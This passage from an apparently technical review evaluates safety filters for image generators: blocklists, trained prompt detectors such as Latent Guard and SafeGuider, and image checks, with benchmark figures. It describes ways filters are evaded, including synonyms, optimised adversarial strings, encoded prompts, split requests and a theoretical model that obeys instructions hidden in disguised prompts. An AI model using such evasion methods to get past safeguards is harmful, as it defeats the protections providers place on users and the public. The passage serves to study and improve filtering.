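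The exact percentages deserve some caution. The researchers screened the prompts with FLUX.1 and dropped any whose pictures lacked the intended concepts or did not look harmful to reviewers, so FLUX.1's near-perfect score is partly a result of selection. The classifier's ratings correlated with those of human experts at 0.83 on the study's own pictures, but at only 0.49 on combinations absent from its training data. Nearly all the pairs in that data were harmful, so the classifier may also have learned to rate a picture as harmful simply because it contains both concepts. Some of the pairs are also debatable, such as rubbish in a city and a sandstorm over a city, since newspapers regularly print such pictures.

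Existing filters varied widely in how many pictures of these combinations they caught. The Stable Diffusion safety checker caught none, as expected from a list of 17 sexual concepts. Q16, a general detector of inappropriate images, caught 53%. NSFW-T, a filter that reads the prompt, caught 83%, and the two together caught 92%. However, the published precision and accuracy imply that the pair also flagged about 35% of the safe items, almost entirely because of NSFW-T, while Q16 alone flagged about 1%. If one request in a hundred contained a harmful combination, and the false-alarm rate were the same for ordinary requests, 97% of the pair's blocks would be mistakes.

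Training image detectors on harmful pairs of concepts helps more than the study's summary suggests. Two detectors that had caught 21% and 25% of the harmful pictures caught 91% and 85% after training on other prompts for the same pairs. They still caught 68% and 70% on pairs absent from their training. But judging from the published scores, about half of what the weaker detector flagged on new pairs was safe.

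Removing concepts from the model worked badly. Zhang and colleagues tried nine suppression methods on SDXL with ten of the pairs. The most effective method raised the share of prompts without a harmful combination from 23% to 45%, largely because the model drew both concepts less often. Preventing pictures of drink-driving this way, for example, could also leave the model less able to draw cars. The model's success with concepts outside the targeted pair fell from 89% to 71%.

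### Why a map of single concepts cannot show this

Two filters can produce identical maps even though they block different prompts. Suppose filter A ignores cars and bottles, and filter B blocks a prompt only if it contains both. An auditor tests "car" in 20 scenes without bottles and "wine bottle" in 20 scenes without cars. Neither filter blocks anything in these tests, but filter B would block a picture of drink-driving and filter A would not. Adding more varied scenes hardly helps. If one car scene in 200 includes a bottle, filter B's blocking probability for "car" is 0.005, and the auditor needs about 600 requests for a 95% chance of seeing even one block. That block would look as if the filter had wrongly blocked a car.

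Any combination that a provider can foresee should have its own row in the map, including drink-driving, which already has a name and a place in the policy. Regression with pair terms can find a few more. But 723 concepts form about 63 million groups of three, and Zhang and colleagues describe harmful scenes that need three or four ordinary objects. They also point out that a new meme or association can make a combination offensive that was innocent a month earlier. The provider cannot list such a combination in advance because it has not yet acquired its offensive meaning.

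### Judging content by its meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) use two proofs in *LLM Censorship* to try to show that filters which judge meaning must fail, whatever is on their lists. Their paper is about language models.

One argument for such gaps uses Rice's theorem, a result from 1953. It states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others don't. A filter therefore cannot recognise every harmful program in a chat model's output. The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real ones, whose inputs and memory are bounded. It is even less relevant to pictures, which are not programs.

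The other proof does cover outputs of limited length. It assumes that

1. the model can follow an instruction to apply any reversible code to its output,
2. the user may know how to reverse the code, and the filter does not know which code the user has in mind, and
3. a coded version of a forbidden text is just as forbidden if the recipient can decode it.

If the provider allows some texts and forbids others, then for every allowed text, some code turns a forbidden text into exactly that text. Any allowed text could therefore be an encoded forbidden one, and by the third assumption the filter must block it. This leaves the provider with only two options, to block everything or to allow everything.

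The proof depends mostly on the third assumption, under which a text's harmfulness depends on what its reader knows. That is reasonable for bomb-making instructions, which are as dangerous after decoding as before. But many image policies concern what viewers see, and a scrambled picture that looks like static isn't offensive until someone unscrambles it. The first assumption is also doubtful for an image model that draws scenes from descriptions, although a system that combines a generator with a chat model and a code interpreter could satisfy it. Glukhov and colleagues add that their proof does not cover filters that examine the request and the output together. Such a filter could detect the instruction to use a code.

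They also argue, independently of this, that a user can request harmless parts in separate conversations and assemble them elsewhere. The filter checks each part separately, so it cannot detect what they will form together. For pictures, the problem of combinations extends beyond the service, because anyone with an image editor can put two permitted pictures together. But the user has to know in advance how the parts fit, and someone with that skill may gain little from the generator.

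Glukhov and colleagues describe how a provider can avoid gaps by listing what users may request instead of what to block. If the service accepts only a fixed set of templates, the provider can check them all beforehand. This could work for a greeting-card website, but not for a general image generator, because people value it for drawing things that nobody thought to list.

### Filters weaker than the model they guard

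A second group of researchers replaced the question of what a filter can decide in principle with the question of what it can decide in the time available. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider a language model behind a filter that examines prompts without access to the model's parameters. Their main theorem has these assumptions:

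1. A certain puzzle takes about t steps to solve, one after another, for anyone who lacks its key, however many processors they use.
2. The model can spend about t steps on each word or piece of a word, while the filter's total running time grows more slowly than tᵋ, for some fixed ε between 0 and 1.
3. Harmless prompts are varied enough to contain a good deal of randomness, and the filter has to accept nearly all of them.

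Then, by the theorem, for any language model there is another that behaves the same way on almost all harmless prompts but also obeys forbidden instructions hidden in disguised prompts. No filter that runs within the time limit can tell the disguised prompts from harmless ones noticeably better than guessing.

The puzzle is a time lock, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996. It asks for the remainder when r raised to the power 2ᵗ is divided by n, the product of two secret primes p and q. Without the primes, the only known way to find it is to square r repeatedly, t times. Whoever chose the primes can finish quickly by first replacing the exponent 2ᵗ with its remainder when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). For example, with p = 5, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the exponent shrinks from 1,024 to 24, and both methods give 16. Real puzzles use enormous primes and far more squarings, so solving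 them takes much longer than setting them. In the proof, an instruction locked in this way replaces the random choices behind an ordinary-looking prompt, and the model has enough time to unlock the instruction while the filter does not.

According to a companion theorem, for some models, no efficient output filter can distinguish harmful outputs from harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The theorem assumes that neither the filter nor the model has access to the true measure of harm, which may take far longer to work out than either can run. For example, a business plan's discriminatory effects may appear only after a company carries it out.

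Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) concludes that there will apparently always be a way around any protections a company builds. That claim is stronger than the theorem, which shows that some models defeat every fast filter, but not that any particular commercial model is one of them.

### How far the proofs reach image generators

The most common objection is that these results describe worst cases, in which the model is built specially to open time locks. Ball and colleagues answer that an outside filter must work for any model it guards, so one counterexample rules out a guarantee. They also cite a flaw in Ethereum contracts that experts considered artificial until someone used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million.

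Their later version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), adds experiments with 1,097 adversarial text prompts. The filter Llama Guard 2 let 34% through as written, and between 66% and 88% when the researchers encoded them in various ways. So filters lose coverage when a prompt takes extra work to read. But the experiments don't measure coverage of the average request, and the theorem doesn't quantify coverage. The theorem is consistent with the high catch rate that OpenAI reported for ChatGPT Images 2.0 in standard mode. A provider that mainly wants to stop casual requests can accept a worst case that few people will find, but not for sexual images of children, where a single determined user can do great damage.

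An output filter largely avoids the problem of reworded requests, because it checks the picture itself. In the test of prompt-injection defences, an output check leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. According to the study, this was because the check ignored the wording, always gave the same verdict on the same output, and only had to look for a few known secrets. An image filter can also ignore the wording and give consistent verdicts, but it has far more to look for. There are endlessly many possible pictures of cigarettes, including ones where they are half hidden, out of focus or painted in the style of Monet, and each new random seed gives the filter another chance to fail. The filter can therefore still miss some pictures of a blocked concept. This gap may well be smaller than the one left by rewording, but its size has to be measured.

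The companion theorem on output filters matters little for pictures. Ball and colleagues write that output filters are "trivial to construct" where harm is easy to recognise, and a viewer can tell immediately whether a picture shows a cigarette. Their assumption fits better where the harm depends on facts outside the picture, such as whether the person in it consented or whether the event took place.

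A provider could also make the filter as capable as the generator, in which case the theorem on prompts would no longer apply. Ball and colleagues object that the provider would then have to ensure that the filter itself is safe, and might as well use it in place of the original model. The second point doesn't hold for images, because a model that understands pictures and policies very well may be unable to draw. An image model also doesn't normally solve puzzles. In a service where a chat model writes the prompt, any decoding happens before the image model runs, so a filter placed between the two can read the result in plain words. Systems that generate images inside the chat model itself may produce no such text to check.

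Cost is a more serious obstacle. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) notes that filters have to decide quickly and within small computing budgets. A filter as expensive to run as the generator would roughly double the computing bill for a service that makes billions of pictures a week. Running a small classifier first saves money, but it can miss a disguised request.

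The theorems also don't rule out checks inside the model. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues that external filters for language models ignore rich evidence in the model's internal activity while it processes a request. An internal check on an image generator might recognise a cigarette whatever the wording. Harmful combinations of permitted concepts look harder to detect. In FLUX.1, Zhang and colleagues could see where the model placed each of the two permitted concepts, but found no separate sign of the harmful meaning. A filter that reads the generator's internal activity would still need separate information about why a bottle matters when it is in the driver's hand.

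## A controlled test of blocklists on synonyms

Researchers can measure how much coverage a blocklist loses to rewording by replacing the listed term in a prompt with another name for the same concept and leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. *Latent Guard* (Liu et al., European Conference on Computer Vision, 2024) used this method. Its models are now several generations old, so its scores are a poor guide to current filters, and the study is mainly useful for its design.

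### Four versions of each prompt

The dataset, CoPro (short for Concepts and Prompts), has 723 harmful concepts in seven categories, such as violence, hate and self-harm. Liu and colleagues had a language model, Mixtral 8x7B, propose concepts and then write captions of up to 20 words, each of which had to contain the exact term for its concept. This gave 56,526 explicit prompts. They then made three more versions of each one:

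- a safe version, in which the language model removed the harmful content,
- a synonym version, with another word for the concept in place of the original term, and
- an optimised version, in which a string of text found by a computer search replaces the term and gives the text encoder nearly the same embedding.

Four versions of 56,526 prompts make the 226,104 in the dataset, which Liu and colleagues released in July 2024.

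The researchers used 578 of the concepts to train their own detector and kept the other 145 for testing only. Each version has 8,172 test prompts for the 578 concepts and 9,826 for the 145. For each group, they ran three tests, mixing the same safe prompts with the explicit prompts in the first, the synonym prompts in the second and the optimised prompts in the third. A filter had to block the unsafe prompts and let the safe ones through.

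### What word matching missed

The simplest filter in the comparison was a word list with substring matching. The list held the 578 concepts in the first group of tests and the 145 in the second. Its accuracy, the share of all prompts it classified correctly, was as follows.

| Wording | 578 concepts | 145 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0.805 | 0.895 |
| Synonym | 0.549 | 0.482 |
| Optimised | 0.587 | 0.494 |

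With equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, a filter that blocks nothing has an accuracy of 0.5. The list of 145 concepts scored slightly below that on synonyms.

Accuracy understates the damage, because half of the prompts in each test are safe and the change of wording doesn't affect them. If C is the coverage and S is the share of safe prompts that the filter lets through, then

accuracy = (C + S)/2.

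For the 145 concepts, C + S is 2 × 0.895 = 1.790 with explicit wording and 2 × 0.482 = 0.964 with synonyms. S is the same in both tests, so coverage fell by 1.790 − 0.964 = 0.826, a rewording gap of about 83 percentage points. Coverage with explicit wording was at most 100%, so the list caught at most 17% of the synonym prompts.

The same equations put limits on the other quantities.

| | 578 concepts | 145 concepts |
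|---|---|---|
| Coverage, explicit | 61% to 100% | 83% to 100% |
| Coverage, synonym | 10% to 49% | 0% to 17% |
| Coverage, optimised | 17% to 56% | 2% to 20% |
| Safe prompts blocked | 0% to 39% | 4% to 21% |

These ranges are linked, so if the list of 145 caught every explicit prompt, it also caught 17% of the synonym prompts and wrongly blocked 21% of the safe ones. The true values are probably close to these figures, because the language model had instructions to use the exact term, though it didn't always do so. In Liu and colleagues' supplement, one explicit prompt for "oppression" contains "oppressed" instead, and the word list missed it.

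The longer list seems to have caught more synonyms and blocked more safe prompts. If it also caught at least 83% of the explicit prompts, which came from the same procedure, then it caught between 31% and 49% of the synonym prompts and blocked between 22% and 39% of the safe ones. Liu and colleagues say it caught more synonyms because a synonym for one concept can be the listed term for another. A list with four times as many entries is more likely to contain such overlaps, and also more likely to match part of a harmless word by accident.

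### Assumptions behind the 17%

The calculation assumes that each test had as many unsafe prompts as safe ones, and that the safe prompts and the list were the same in every test. The description of the dataset supports these assumptions, but a table in the supplement casts some doubt on the equal numbers. It reports that image classifiers judged 1,186 pictures from synonym prompts inappropriate, or 22.3% of the total, which implies about 5,300 synonym prompts. The corresponding figures for explicit prompts imply 8,172, which is the size of the test set for the 578 concepts.

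If the synonym set for the 145 concepts was smaller in the same proportion, safe prompts made up more of that test, and the low accuracy limits coverage to about 1% instead of 17%. Every synonym prompt comes from an explicit one, so synonym prompts should never outnumber safe ones, and 17% remains an upper limit.

The size of the test sets makes the result look more precise than it is. The 9,826 explicit prompts cover only 145 concepts, about 68 each, and a concept's synonyms may all match the list or all miss it. If this were true of every concept, the test would be as precise as one with 145 independent prompts, and the margin on the 83-point loss would still be only about ±6 points.

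A word list therefore scores high only when the test prompts contain the listed words. The keyword list made for a newer benchmark, *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), was 92.9% accurate on that benchmark's own prompts, close to the 89.5% here for explicit wording.

### How the detector compares a prompt with the list

Liu and colleagues' own detector, also called Latent Guard, checks a prompt in four steps:

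1. The encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers for each word. The numbers for the listed concepts are already in storage.
2. For each listed concept, a small trained layer gives every word in the prompt a weight according to its relevance to that concept.
3. The layer combines the words, in proportion to their weights, into one embedding of the prompt for that concept.
4. The detector blocks the prompt if the cosine similarity between this embedding and the concept's own exceeds the threshold for at least one concept.

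The second step is called cross-attention. The layer computes a relevance score s for each word and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of word j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …).

In the prompt "sailor lights cigarette", the three words might score 0, 0 and 3 for the listed concept "cigarette". Their weights would then be 0.05, 0.05 and 0.91, so the embedding would consist almost entirely of "cigarette". For the listed concept "canoe", all three words might score 0, and each would get a weight of one third. The prompt has a different embedding for every entry on the list. The real layer does this 16 times in parallel with different scores and merges the results.

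The training method is called contrastive. In each round, the program takes 64 concepts with an explicit prompt and a safe prompt for each. It moves each concept's own explicit prompt closer to it and the other 127 prompts, including the safe version of that same explicit prompt, further away. In its usual form, the quantity to minimise for one concept is

−ln [exp(a/τ) / (exp(a/τ) + Σ exp(bᵢ/τ))],

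where a is the similarity to the matching prompt, the bᵢ are the similarities to the others, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the method punishes near misses. Suppose τ = 0.1, a = 0.8 and there is only one other prompt, the safe version. If its similarity is also 0.8, the loss is 0.69. Pushing it down to 0.6 reduces the loss to 0.13. The two prompts share most of their words, so the layer can achieve this only by using the words that differ.

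Training on the safe versions mattered most. Liu and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt lies closer to the list than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the measure doesn't depend on the threshold. The full detector had an AUC of 0.913 on synonyms for the 145 new concepts. Training without the safe versions lowered it to 0.611. Replacing cross-attention with a simpler layer lowered it only to 0.896, although the drop was larger for optimised text.

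The layer has 1.3 million parameters, compared with 63 million in the encoder, and trains in half an hour on one consumer graphics card. Adding a concept to the list doesn't require retraining, but the threshold may need to change. If each entry wrongly matched one harmless prompt in 2,000, independently of the others, a list of 145 entries would block 7% of harmless prompts and a list of 578 would block 25%. A provider should therefore check for over-blocking after adding many concepts.

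### How the detector scored

On the 145 concepts absent from its training, the detector had almost the same accuracy with all three wordings.

| Filter | Explicit | Synonym | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 0.895 | 0.482 | 0.494 |
| CLIP embeddings | 0.672 | 0.572 | 0.533 |
| BERT embeddings | 0.739 | 0.594 | 0.512 |
| Language model without a list | 0.746 | 0.757 | 0.862 |
| Latent Guard | 0.867 | 0.824 | 0.819 |

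Word matching takes less computation than the detector and scored higher, 0.895 to 0.867, when the blocklist was short and users explicitly named what they wanted. On the 578 training concepts, the detector scored higher, 0.868 to 0.805, probably because the longer word list blocked more safe prompts.

The equation for accuracy also applies to the detector, which used a single threshold throughout. Its rewording gap on the 145 concepts was 2 × (0.867 − 0.824), or about 9 percentage points, versus 83 for word matching. The published accuracies show only that it caught between 65% and 91% of the synonym prompts and blocked at most 27% of the safe ones. A provider would want to know whether the over-blocking is nearer 0% or 27%.

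The rows for CLIP and BERT, an older language model, give the results of comparing ready-made embeddings without any training. Both did poorly even on explicit wording, and on synonyms they were only 7 to 9 points better than guessing. Comparing meanings instead of letters therefore isn't enough to close the rewording gap, because the comparison also has to ignore the parts of the sentence unrelated to the blocked concept.

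The language model, a version of WizardLM with 7 billion parameters, judged each prompt without a list. It was the best of the five on optimised text, perhaps because a meaningless string in the middle of a sentence looks suspicious. It took 0.383 seconds per prompt, several hundred times as long as the detector. Current language models are much stronger, so its accuracy figures for the other two wordings are probably the most outdated in the table.

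Using one threshold for all the tests probably reduced the detector's accuracy. For explicit prompts about the 578 training concepts, its AUC was 0.985. If the scores of safe and unsafe prompts followed bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would give an accuracy of about 0.94, but the detector's accuracy was 0.868. A shared threshold is still the fairer test, because a provider can't know how a user will word a request.

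Liu and colleagues recommend using the methods together. In their pipeline, a word list checks the prompt first, the detector examines whatever passes, the image model steers away from unsafe content during denoising, and an output filter checks the picture. The word list would catch the explicit prompts that the detector misses. But a harmless prompt would then have to pass both text filters, so more harmless prompts would be blocked unless both filters wrongly block the same ones.

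### What happens with a shorter list

To find out how much the detector depends on its list, Liu and colleagues deleted entries at random and repeated the tests. They also did this with the list of 578 concepts on Unsafe Diffusion, a set of prompts from outside CoPro.

| Share of list kept | Unsafe Diffusion | 578 training concepts, explicit | 145 new concepts, explicit | 145 new concepts, synonym |
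|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.794 | 0.868 | 0.867 | 0.824 |
| 50% | 0.600 | 0.861 | 0.809 | 0.777 |
| 25% | 0.560 | 0.849 | 0.740 | 0.709 |
| 10% | 0.548 | 0.810 | 0.620 | 0.615 |

On the outside prompts, removing half the list lowered accuracy by 19 points, and the next cuts reduced it much less because it had little further to fall. A provider that chose carefully which entries to remove would probably lose less accuracy, since it could keep those that users' prompts match most often.

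On the training concepts, deleting entries made surprisingly little difference. With only a tenth of the list left, accuracy was still 0.810, so C + S = 1.62. S can't exceed 1, so the detector blocked at least 62% of the explicit prompts. If the prompts were spread evenly over the concepts, only about 10% of them had their own concept on the list, so most of the blocks came from matches with other entries.

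A plot of the embeddings suggests why. Although the training only rewards matching a prompt to its concept, the layer also separated safe prompts from unsafe ones in general, which surprised the researchers. It had learned to detect general harmfulness more than specific concepts such as oppression. This helps the detector generalise to synonyms but makes the list less exact. If a provider deletes "cigarette" because its policy now allows smoking, the detector may still block prompts about cigarettes because they are close to another entry. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a blocked prompt that its concept is on the list.

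The detector identifies a concept better when the right entry is on its list. With the full list of training concepts, the entry closest to an explicit prompt was correct 93% of the time. A provider could log that entry with each block and give the user a reason, much as it could with a word list.

### Prompts from two other datasets

The same language model generated CoPro's training and test prompts, so Liu and colleagues also tested the filters, with the list of 578 concepts, on two sets from other sources. According to *DiffGuard* (2024), a paper on another prompt filter, the Unsafe Diffusion set combines 933 prompts, mostly from the forum 4chan and the prompt-sharing site Lexica, with 500 harmless captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The other set, I2P++, adds COCO captions to I2P, a collection of prompts people wrote for image generators, which often produce inappropriate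 pictures.

| Filter | Unsafe Diffusion | I2P++ |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 0.472 | 0.485 |
| CLIP embeddings | 0.726 | 0.526 |
| BERT embeddings | 0.699 | 0.671 |
| Language model without a list | 0.752 | 0.650 |
| Latent Guard | 0.794 | 0.701 |

The detector came first on both sets, but its 79% on the Unsafe Diffusion test may be less impressive than it seems. If that test used the mix above and counted all 933 collected prompts as unsafe, a filter that blocked everything would have an accuracy of 933/1,433, or 65%. The detector's 60% with half the list would then be worse than blocking everything, which suggests that the researchers kept the threshold they had chosen for the full list.

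The main comparison used thresholds chosen on the outside dataset itself. A provider would have no labelled sample of future prompts to tune the detector on, so its accuracy in use would probably be lower. Word matching has no threshold, so this doesn't affect it. Its score on the same mix implies that it caught between 19% and 40% of the unsafe prompts. The lower figure applies if it blocked no harmless captions, and the higher if it blocked 39% of them, the most that the CoPro results allow.

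In a separate test, Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated one picture for each prompt. A blank image replaced every picture whose prompt a filter had blocked, and two image classifiers counted the inappropriate pictures that remained. Without a filter, 47.1% of the pictures generated from the Unsafe Diffusion prompts were inappropriate. Word matching reduced this to 31.5%, the language model to 13.8% and Latent Guard to 2.9%. With no prompt filter, a version of the image model with sexual content removed still produced inappropriate pictures for 32.1% of the prompts.

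The 2.9% is impressive, but a filter that over-blocks can also score well on this measure, and one that blocks everything scores a perfect 0%. The drop from 47.1% to 2.9% means that the detector stopped 94% of the inappropriate pictures. If it caught 94% of all the collected prompts, then an accuracy of 0.794 implies that it also blocked almost half of the harmless captions. It may have blocked far fewer, since the prompts that produce inappropriate pictures may be the easiest to recognise. The study doesn't report the actual share of COCO captions that the detector blocked.

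Liu and colleagues also trained a classifier on the same CoPro prompts to label them safe or unsafe without a list. On the outside sets, its accuracy was 0.737 for Unsafe Diffusion and 0.654 for I2P++, both about five points below the list-based detector. Checking prompts against named concepts seems to have helped when the prompts differed from the training data.

### Synthetic prompts and an old encoder

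CoPro counts a prompt as "unsafe" if it is about one of the 723 concepts, whether or not a policy would forbid the picture. One synonym prompt in the supplement describes a young girl proudly showing the wounds from a fall off her bicycle. Most providers would want to allow that picture, yet a filter that let the prompt through was marked wrong. The coverage figures therefore measure how well a filter recognises the concepts, not the share of policy violations it would stop.

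The two image classifiers judged only 23% of the pictures generated from the explicit prompts to be inappropriate, compared with 47% for Unsafe Diffusion. In *AlignGuard*, a later paper with the same first author, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) attribute the low share to the language model that wrote the prompts. They raised the share to 43% for the same 723 concepts by using another model and new instructions. According to the *Latent Guard* supplement, the classifiers may also miss harm in generated pictures.

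The harm rate was about the same for explicit prompts (23.2%), synonyms (22.3%) and optimised text (22.1%). This supports the assumption that replacing the term barely changed the request, although it doesn't prove that each picture still showed the concept. If the synonyms had mostly produced harmless pictures, it would have mattered little that the word list didn't block them.

The safe prompts are probably too easy to distinguish from the harmful ones. The researchers told the language model to turn each harmful sentence into a "very positive statement", so a picture of marks around someone's neck became one of a necklace of flowers. A detector can tell the two apart partly by the safe prompt's cheerful tone. Over-blocking is likely to be higher for ordinary harmless prompts about subjects such as war memorials, horror films and hospital wards.

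The synonyms also cover only some of the ways people reword requests. Users can describe an object without naming it, switch languages or spread the idea over several sentences. Word matching should miss most of those rewordings too. But the detector's 9-point gap applies to sentences in which a single term has changed, and it could be much wider for a full description. The language model was given only the concept, not the sentence, when it proposed a synonym, and some of the results are ungrammatical. It was also asked for synonyms as negative as the original, which suits a detector that has learned to recognise harmful language, so a neutral description would be a harder test.

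Unlike the word list, the detector depends on a particular text encoder. Liu and colleagues used CLIP's, which Stable Diffusion 1.5 also uses. When they trained the layer on OpenCLIP, the encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.1, accuracy on synonyms for the 145 new concepts fell from 0.824 to 0.779. Each new encoder needs its own layer, and recent encoders are over a hundred times larger than CLIP's. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *SafeGuider* that the pattern their newer detector relies on also appears in the larger T5-XXL encoder, and *InGuard* (2026) tests detectors inside current models such as Qwen-Image-2512.

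Liu and colleagues recommend that anyone who adopts Latent Guard generate new training prompts, because attackers can use the published weights to practise against the detector on their own computers. With new prompts, a provider could also replace the 723 concepts with those in its own policy and use neutral sentences as the safe versions.

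## Benchmarks of prompt and image filters in 2025 and 2026

In the synonym test in *Latent Guard*, a language model wrote the sentences and only one term changed in each. Researchers have since tested filters on prompts that people typed into image generators, and on the generated images. Their results for word lists seem to conflict, since one list caught about a sixth of the harmful prompts and another stopped about 85%.

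### Two word lists

In *JailbreakDiffBench* (2025), Jin, Weng and colleagues tested a ready-made word list alongside trained classifiers, commercial moderation services and language models. They gathered 8,797 supposedly harmful prompts from sources such as 4chan and a log of Stable Diffusion users' prompts, had people relabel them, and kept 3,750 in nine categories. They added 10,000 harmless prompts from the same log and 2,000 harmful prompts from MMA, an attack in which a computer search replaces the words that make a prompt recognizably harmful.

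The published detection rates combine ordinary and altered prompts, but the two can be separated using the rates by category. MMA's prompts are all designed to produce nudity, so the fairest comparison is with the ordinary sexual prompts.

| Filter | All ordinary harmful prompts caught | Ordinary sexual prompts caught | Altered prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 17% | 31% | 13% | 1.6% |
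| Trained classifier | 77% | 87% | 96% | 14.6% |
| Microsoft Azure | 17% | 46% | 61% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI moderation | 30% | 70% | 70% | 0.1% |
| Google moderation | 74% | 71% | 80% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 90% | 93% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 93% | 93% | 54.8% |

The word list's coverage fell by more than half on the altered prompts, while the other filters' coverage did not fall. These results only approximate the effect of rewording, because the altered prompts are not altered copies of the ordinary ones.

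The low rates for Azure and OpenAI probably have more to do with thresholds than with ability. OpenAI's service had the highest AUC of all the filters, 0.933, so it was the best at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones. But its cut-off was so high that it missed most of the harmful prompts, while flagging almost none of the harmless ones. GPT-4o flagged more than half of the harmless prompts. Adding a few examples to its instructions reduced that share to 29%, while its detection rate on all the harmful prompts fell only from 91% to 87%.

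Coverage also varied widely by category. The word list caught 6% of disinformation prompts and 47% of abuse prompts. The trained classifier caught 94% of harassment prompts but 45% of copyright-infringing prompts. OpenAI's service caught 5% of the copyright-infringing prompts.

The high figure for word lists comes from *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, a set of 6,432 prompts in 14 categories. The set began as 12,251 prompts, some from older datasets and some written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o then edited every prompt to state the risk clearly. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers ran the prompts on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX and kept those whose images showed the intended content. They also wrote a new word list for the 14 categories, because existing lists did not cover them.

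The filters were tested on two pictures per prompt, generated with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The next table gives the share of prompts for which at least one risky picture got through, overall and for four of the categories.

| Filter | All categories | Explicit pornography | Bloody content | Logos | Other disturbing content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 98% | 68% | 74% | 79% |
| Word list | 12% | 2% | 12% | 2% | 29% |
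| Trained classifier | 17% | 1% | 26% | 63% | 39% |
| Image check for sexual content | 66% | 17% | 67% | 74% | 79% |
| Q16 image check | 51% | 83% | 18% | 72% | 37% |
| All four | 9% | 0% | 11% | 2% | 26% |

The word list reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 79% to 12%, so it stopped about 85% of those that would otherwise have succeeded. The trained classifier stopped 78%. The same classifier caught 77% of the ordinary prompts in Jin and colleagues' test, which suggests that the two sets of prompts are about equally hard for a filter that uses the whole prompt. The difference between the word lists' results therefore comes mostly from the lists themselves and from how plainly the prompts name the forbidden thing.

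The list did worst on "other disturbing content", a category with no fixed vocabulary. The published comparison includes only risky prompts, so it doesn't measure how many harmless ones the list would block.

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* also tests filters on reworded prompts. Garbled, machine-made strings got past the word list but rarely past the trained classifier, consistent with the MMA results above. The classifier did much worse when a language model reworded the prompts in natural sentences, for example with metaphors. A high detection rate on garbled prompts is therefore weak evidence that a filter will catch the rewordings ordinary users would write.

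### Checks on the finished picture

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* concludes that risks are easier to detect in prompts than in pictures. This may only be true of the two image filters in its table, one of which detects little besides nudity. Jin and colleagues tested a wider range of image filters on 5,439 harmful and 6,000 harmless pictures from ten image models, and people checked every label.

| Image check | Harmful pictures caught | Harmless pictures flagged |
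|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 4% | 0.3% |
| Microsoft Azure | 21% | 0.1% |
| Q16 | 41% | 6.4% |
| LlavaGuard, an open vision-language model | 45% | 4.1% |
| Multi-headed detector | 54% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 2.9% |

GPT-4o was a much better filter for pictures than for text. It flagged 55% of the harmless prompts but only 3% of the harmless pictures. Part of this difference may come from how the researchers chose the harmless pictures, since they used a harmfulness score to pick the prompts that generated them.

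Image checks tend to do worse on pictures unlike those in their training data. Li, Shi and colleagues, in *T2ISafety* (2025), measured this with the F1 score, which combines coverage with precision:

F1 = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage).

A filter with a precision of 0.9 and a coverage of 0.5 has an F1 of 0.64. The multi-headed detector scored 0.94 on its developers' own dataset, 0.50 on another set of unsafe pictures and 0.18 on a set of real photographs. Another detector, PerspectiveVision, scored 0.81 on its own dataset and 0.50 on the multi-headed detector's dataset.

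Li and colleagues collected 70,000 prompts from public datasets, used language models to sort them into categories, and generated pictures from some of them. They added real photographs to make a set of 68,000 pictures, and at least two people labelled each one. They trained a checker, ImageGuard, on most of this set. It scored 0.78 for toxic content and 0.88 for privacy violations on their test pictures, but about 0.7 on each of three outside datasets, where its lead over other checkers was also smaller. The researchers' own test required a checker to name the right category as well as spot the violation, which lowered the scores of general models such as GPT-4o (0.47 for toxic content).

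### SafeGuider

Some newer defences aim at reworded prompts. SafeGuider, by Qi and colleagues, checks the embedding of the marker that a text encoder adds at the end of every prompt. This embedding summarises the whole request because the encoder gathers information from all the words into the marker. A small neural network turns the embedding into a safety score between 0 and 1. If the score is 0.5 or lower, SafeGuider looks for words it can delete to raise the score to a stricter threshold while keeping the embedding similar to the original. The image model then draws what remains, and an auditor would have to record the result as a silent alteration.

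The network was trained on about 16,000 prompts, including harmless captions, reworded harmful requests and MMA prompts. It missed 1.4% to 5.5% of reworded prompts from datasets it had not seen, and fewer than 0.5% of those with machine-made strings. It wrongly flagged 0.70% of held-out captions from its training source and 0.15% of COCO photo captions, compared with 35% of COCO captions for the trained classifier in the tables above.

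These results are less impressive given the test prompts. Several of them come from tests on I2P, the collection of user-written prompts that *Latent Guard* also used. Jin and colleagues had people relabel all 4,703 of its prompts, and 36% were judged harmless or irrelevant to safety. SafeGuider let through at most 5.5% of I2P. If those labels are right and both teams used the same prompts, it must have flagged at least 85% of the harmless or irrelevant ones.

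The network probably learned to tell two styles of writing apart. Its harmless examples were plain photo captions, while many of the harmful ones were written in the style that users of image generators prefer. The labels are somewhat uncertain, because a prompt that reads as harmless can still produce an offensive picture. But a false-alarm rate on captions is weak evidence of how often SafeGuider would interfere with ordinary users' prompts.

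The relabelling also makes the competing filters look better. Qi and colleagues report that OpenAI's moderation service missed 97% of I2P's non-sexual prompts. Under the new labels, a further 35% of I2P raises only copyright questions. If the same proportions hold among the non-sexual prompts, about 70% of them contain nothing that a filter for sexual, violent or hateful content should catch.

### AEGIS

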